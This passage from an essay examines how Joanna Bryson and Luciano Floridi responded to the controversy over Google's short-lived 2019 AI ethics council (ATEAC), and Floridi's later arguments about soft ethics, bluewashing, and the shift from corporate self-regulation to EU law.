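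James also thought Google should have stood firm, but Bryson would have accepted either a defence of the appointment or a correction, which could have meant removing James, as the petition asked. Bryson objected that Google neither explained its choice nor changed it.

Bryson wrote in a tweet reproduced by The Register that she had thought there were enough smart people at Google for it to have some process "for either communicating or improving decisions", but "the people who called me naive were right". She was still defending the council itself four days later. But if Google could not respond to criticism of its choice of advisers, there is some reason to doubt how well it would have responded to the advisers' criticism of its policies. In Google's favour, changing a draft in private is much easier than reversing a public appointment during a political row. Bryson remained hopeful that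 the company wanted help with hard problems and thought it should find another way to get it.

At the CogX festival in June 2019, Bryson said that dealing with Google was worthwhile "because it is a world power", as quoted in Futurism's *Professor*. She argued that a national government can govern the small and medium-sized companies within its borders, but that no single government is in charge of all the countries where Google has an impact. Lawmakers therefore needed to negotiate with such companies and bring them "into the world order", which included getting them to pay their taxes. This fits her reasons for joining the council, since people talk to a great power even when they distrust it. But ATEAC's members lacked a government's power to legislate and tax, and could negotiate only by giving their opinions and threatening to leave.

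Bryson has since added two notes to her April post. Ten days after publishing it, she linked to a new paper by other researchers, *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, whose title suits her argument for political diversity. In August 2024 she added a postscript about two of her former colleagues, William Burns and James. Burns had become head of the CIA under President Biden. For James, she quoted at length from Wikipedia's article on the Heritage Foundation, which said that conservatives and Trump allies had criticised the foundation's positions and management under James. In October 2021 Heritage announced that Kevin Roberts would replace James. Roberts described Heritage's role as "institutionalizing Trumpism", and Bryson noted that he seemed to have still been in charge when Heritage wrote Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump administration.

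Bryson did not say what readers should conclude. Burns's later career supports her view that Google had chosen people with influence, though he would have finished his year on the council well before he ran the CIA. In the passage about James, Bryson seems to suggest that the protesters had targeted a relatively moderate conservative, and that the people who followed James were harder to talk to. That gives some support to Bryson's hope of persuading James. It does not answer the petition, which was about James's statements on trans people and immigrants. She could be more moderate than her successor on those subjects and still hold the views the employees objected to.

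## Luciano Floridi's decision to stay and his later judgement

Luciano Floridi, like Bryson, chose to stay on the council, but he condemned James's appointment much more firmly than Bryson did and told Google to remove James. In 2021, after concluding that technology companies were not going to regulate themselves, he cited the council as one example.

### The statement of April 2019

Floridi explained himself in a statement that Piper quoted from Facebook and that The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) called a blog post. Both probably quote the same text, because Piper's extract ends with Floridi asking what he should do if James stayed, and The Register's gives his answer. He linked to the employees' petition, so he wrote the statement after the petition appeared on Monday 1 April. He was still weighing whether to resign, so he must have written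 it before Google closed the council on Thursday.

Floridi said that asking for James's advice was "a grave error" that "sends the wrong message about the nature and goals" of the council. He also thought Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views in a broader context". He doesn't explain in either extract what a better understanding of representation would be. He probably meant that adding an opinion to an ethics panel simply because many people hold it does not make the panel representative. If so, he was rejecting the reason Google had given Bryson, that it needed to convince Republicans as well as everyone else.

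The Register wrote that Floridi backed the employees' campaign. He did support its demand, since he hoped James would resign and had "personally recommended" that Google remove her. He was therefore already advising Google on the council's membership before its first meeting.

Floridi did not know in advance who else would be on the panel, so he may never have agreed to serve with James. If so, his first real chance to decide whether to serve with her came in the days after the announcement.

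### Why he wanted to try first

Floridi asked what would be "the right moral stance to take" if James neither resigned nor lost her seat. He could leave, as Acquisti had, or stay and oppose her. According to The Register, he thought the council was a "good idea" and that it was important for people to stay and challenge James. He wished Google had never asked her to join, but since it had asked him too, he would double his efforts to support "the voice of reason and knowledge" and to encourage respect for human diversity. Resigning might be the only solution later, "if I fail to make any positive difference", but he was not convinced he should do it "before even trying".

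One advantage of Floridi's decision to stay was that it was easier to reverse than resigning. A member who stays can still resign a few months later, knowing more about how the company treats its advisers, but can hardly come back after resigning. If staying does little harm in the meantime, it makes sense to wait.

Critics of the council thought it did harm straight away. A respected philosopher's name helps a company to present its panel as serious from the day of the announcement, whatever he later says in meetings. *Professor Floridi appointed to Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council*, a news item from Exeter College, Floridi's Oxford college, is a small example. The college repeated Google's own descriptions on its website, saying that the eight members would bring "diverse perspectives" and describing James only as a public policy expert with long experience of government.

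Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher, welcomed the council's closure in a comment quoted by Common Dreams. She praised the people who had demanded a technology ethics centred on justice, "not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". Floridi's promise to argue with James would not have satisfied someone who held that view, because arguing with her as a fellow adviser would have meant accepting her place on the panel.

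Floridi's statement weakens this objection. Google gained less from a member who publicly accused it of a grave error than from one who said nothing, and if it had kept James, reporters could have quoted Floridi's criticism whenever the council published anything. But Floridi objected only to James's appointment. He endorsed the rest of the project by calling the council a good idea, while critics such as Ben Wagner would have opposed it with any membership.

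Floridi also set himself a vague test. He did not say what would count as a positive difference, or how long he would give himself to make one. Piper called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position". A member in that position could achieve little in three meetings and still hope that the fourth would go better. Floridi could have announced a condition, such as leaving unless Google published the members' recommendations. That would have given him some leverage over the company and let the public judge whether he kept his word.

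His wish to stay and challenge James raises another difficulty, since she would have been one of eight advisers whom Google could ignore. Nobody needed to stay to counter her unless she was likely to affect Google's policies, and in that case the employees had good reason to want her removed. Floridi could reply that he agreed she should be removed, and planned to stay and challenge her only if Google refused. That is a reasonable second-best plan, though Piper found it "hard to imagine the two working together" after what he had written.

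### Google's earlier council

Floridi had some reason to expect that a Google council could be useful, because he had already served on one. In July 2014 his department announced that he would advise the company on the "right to be forgotten" (Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google's Advisory Council* (2014)). A complaint by a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, had made the issue urgent. Google searches for his name prominently showed a 1998 newspaper notice about the repossession of a property he had co-owned. The Spanish data protection authority let the newspaper keep the notice online but told Google to remove its links to it.

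In May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case that people could ask search companies to stop linking to personal information that was "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant, or excessive", as Pacific Standard's *Google's Philosopher* summarised it. *Google's Philosopher* said that in practice the ruling "passed the buck". Google now had to decide which requests to grant and wanted advice on how to do so.

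That September the council began its public discussions in Madrid, with Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, taking part. *Google ethics tour* (Floridi, 2014), written by the end of the month, discusses the third meeting, in Paris. One question was whether Google should tell readers when it had removed a link. Such a notice makes the removal public but can also draw attention to the person who requested it.

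Floridi (2021) compared ATEAC with the 2014 council in *From self-regulation to legal compliance*, an article for techUK, the trade association of Britain's technology companies. He wrote that the 2014 council had "some success" and marked the coming of age of self-regulation. He called ATEAC "patently ill-conceived and very short-lived".

He did not give detailed reasons for either judgement, but the councils differed in ways that support him. The 2014 council had a specific problem that Google could not set aside, because the court had ruled and people could take a refused request to the authorities. ATEAC was to advise on a charter that Google had written for itself and was free to change. The 2014 council also held discussions in public, while Google had planned only a report on ATEAC's discussions.

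However, these differences make the 2014 council an odd example of self-regulation. Its members were helping a company carry out a court's decision. Their relative success suggests that outside advice works better once the law obliges a company to act, and this supports Floridi's later preference for law more strongly than anything that happened to ATEAC.

### A good idea, badly conceived

Floridi's phrase "patently ill-conceived" does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind about the council, which he had earlier called a good idea. He may have liked the idea of Google taking outside advice and thought it had planned this council badly. In 2019 he had already written that James's appointment sent the wrong message about the council's goals. But "ill-conceived" is a broader criticism than one bad appointment, and he did not mention James in the 2021 article. He may also have been thinking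 of how Google chose the members, the small number of meetings or the lack of a definite task.

Floridi did not say in 2019 or 2021 whether Google was right to dissolve the council. In 2019, writing before the closure, he wanted the council to continue without James, but was willing to sit on it with her for a time if that was impossible. In 2021 he treated the council's short life as a sign that self-regulation was failing. That view is compatible with thinking either that Google should have removed James and kept the council, or that by 4 April it had no better choice than to close it.

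### Soft ethics and bluewashing

Floridi had often defended self-regulation, and in 2021 he still wrote that it "was not a bad idea". He thought companies could in theory have set standards faster than legislators and with more insight into their own technology. He also thought they could have prevented some disasters, prepared themselves for later laws, and perhaps improved those laws by trying things out first.

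Floridi calls it soft ethics when a company complies with the law and then does more than the law requires because it ought to, for example by paying its staff above the legal minimum. Soft ethics assumes that the law is morally acceptable. Where it is not, he thinks people need hard ethics, the ordinary reasoning about right and wrong that can justify changing a law. He thought companies could rely on soft ethics mainly in the European Union, and that hard ethics was needed in the United States to change the rules on net neutrality, which concern whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally.

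ATEAC only partly fits this scheme. In 2019 few laws dealt specifically with facial recognition, so Google had few such legal requirements to meet before going beyond them. Floridi also saw a use for self-regulation where legislation did not yet exist, which may be why he thought the council worth joining. But in such cases the public has no law to rely on if the company abandons its own standard.

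Floridi calls the abuse of voluntary ethics "bluewashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A company bluewashes when it makes misleading claims about the ethics of its digital products, or takes superficial measures, to look more ethical than it is. In 2019, after ATEAC had closed, he listed advisory groups that are powerless or not critical enough among these measures. He mentioned ATEAC's closure as one of the debates in which ethical risks of this general kind had come up, but did not accuse Google of bluewashing.

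Floridi used a separate term, "ethics lobbying", for exploiting ethics to delay or weaken legislation. Wagner and others called both practices "ethics-washing", but a company can do one without the other. For example, ATEAC might have been an empty gesture that had no effect on legislation, or its members might have given Google good advice while the company's lobbyists cited the council as a reason not to pass new laws.

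Floridi's remedy for bluewashing was that companies should publish evidence of what they do, and that the people they want to impress, including members of advisory councils, should learn how to check it. ATEAC's members would have had only four meetings in which to learn this.

### From self-regulation to law

Floridi argued that self-regulation had failed, citing ATEAC, the hundreds of ethical codes and guidelines that industry had produced for AI, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He thought the problem was that companies' senior executives had no strategy for changing deeply ingrained attitudes and behaviour, not necessarily that companies lacked resources or skill in public relations.

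ATEAC is good evidence for this point about executives, since Google neither defended its choice of members nor corrected it. It is weaker evidence against self-regulation in general, because the council closed before it could give any advice, and nobody learned whether Google would have followed it. A company that chose its advisers more carefully might also have done better.

Facebook's Oversight Board, founded in 2020, would have been a fairer test, since it can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts. Floridi dismissed it as "an anachronism" because he thought it had come too late, when "the law has caught up". He did not discuss how well it worked.

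By law he meant mainly European law. The EU's data protection regulation already applied, and the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act were still to come. He expected a "vast Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread to other countries because international companies find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. He ended the article by quoting "compel them to come in", from the parable in Luke's gospel about a host whose guests refuse his invitation.

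Floridi still thought outside advisers were useful, and he had worked for public bodies as well as for Google. In 2016 he was one of six members of an ethics group that the EU's data protection supervisor had set up (*Digital Ethics, Facebook, and Bentham's Panopticon*, Blog of the APA, 2016). He also belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, four days after Google closed ATEAC. Companies also took part in that group, and Floridi credited it with providing the ethical framework for the AI Act.

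The Commission could propose laws based on the advice it received, so its advisers had a means of influence that ATEAC's members lacked. But the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, five years after the guidelines. Bryson's argument for advising companies concerned such periods, when a technology is already in use but the law governing it has not been passed, and Floridi's article offers little alternative for them.

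Floridi still saw a role for voluntary ethics. In 2021 he rejected self-regulation only as the "default and main option", and he expected companies to have a significant role beyond their legal duties. He kept the distinction between hard and soft ethics in his 2023 book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of the book, explains hard ethics as "laws we must obey" and soft ethics as norms we should follow. This slightly oversimplifies hard ethics, which Floridi also uses to judge whether a law is good. Ugo Pagallo, one of the contributors, agreed with him that soft ethics could help where fear or ignorance keeps people from using a technology that would benefit them.

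Floridi was right that the legislation was coming. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act in 2022, two years before the AI Act. But law has not replaced voluntary standards as fully as he expected. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems. The Syndicate introduction criticizes "current deregulatory approaches to AI" aimed only at getting there before others. Google's charter, which the company cut back in 2025, is still voluntary.
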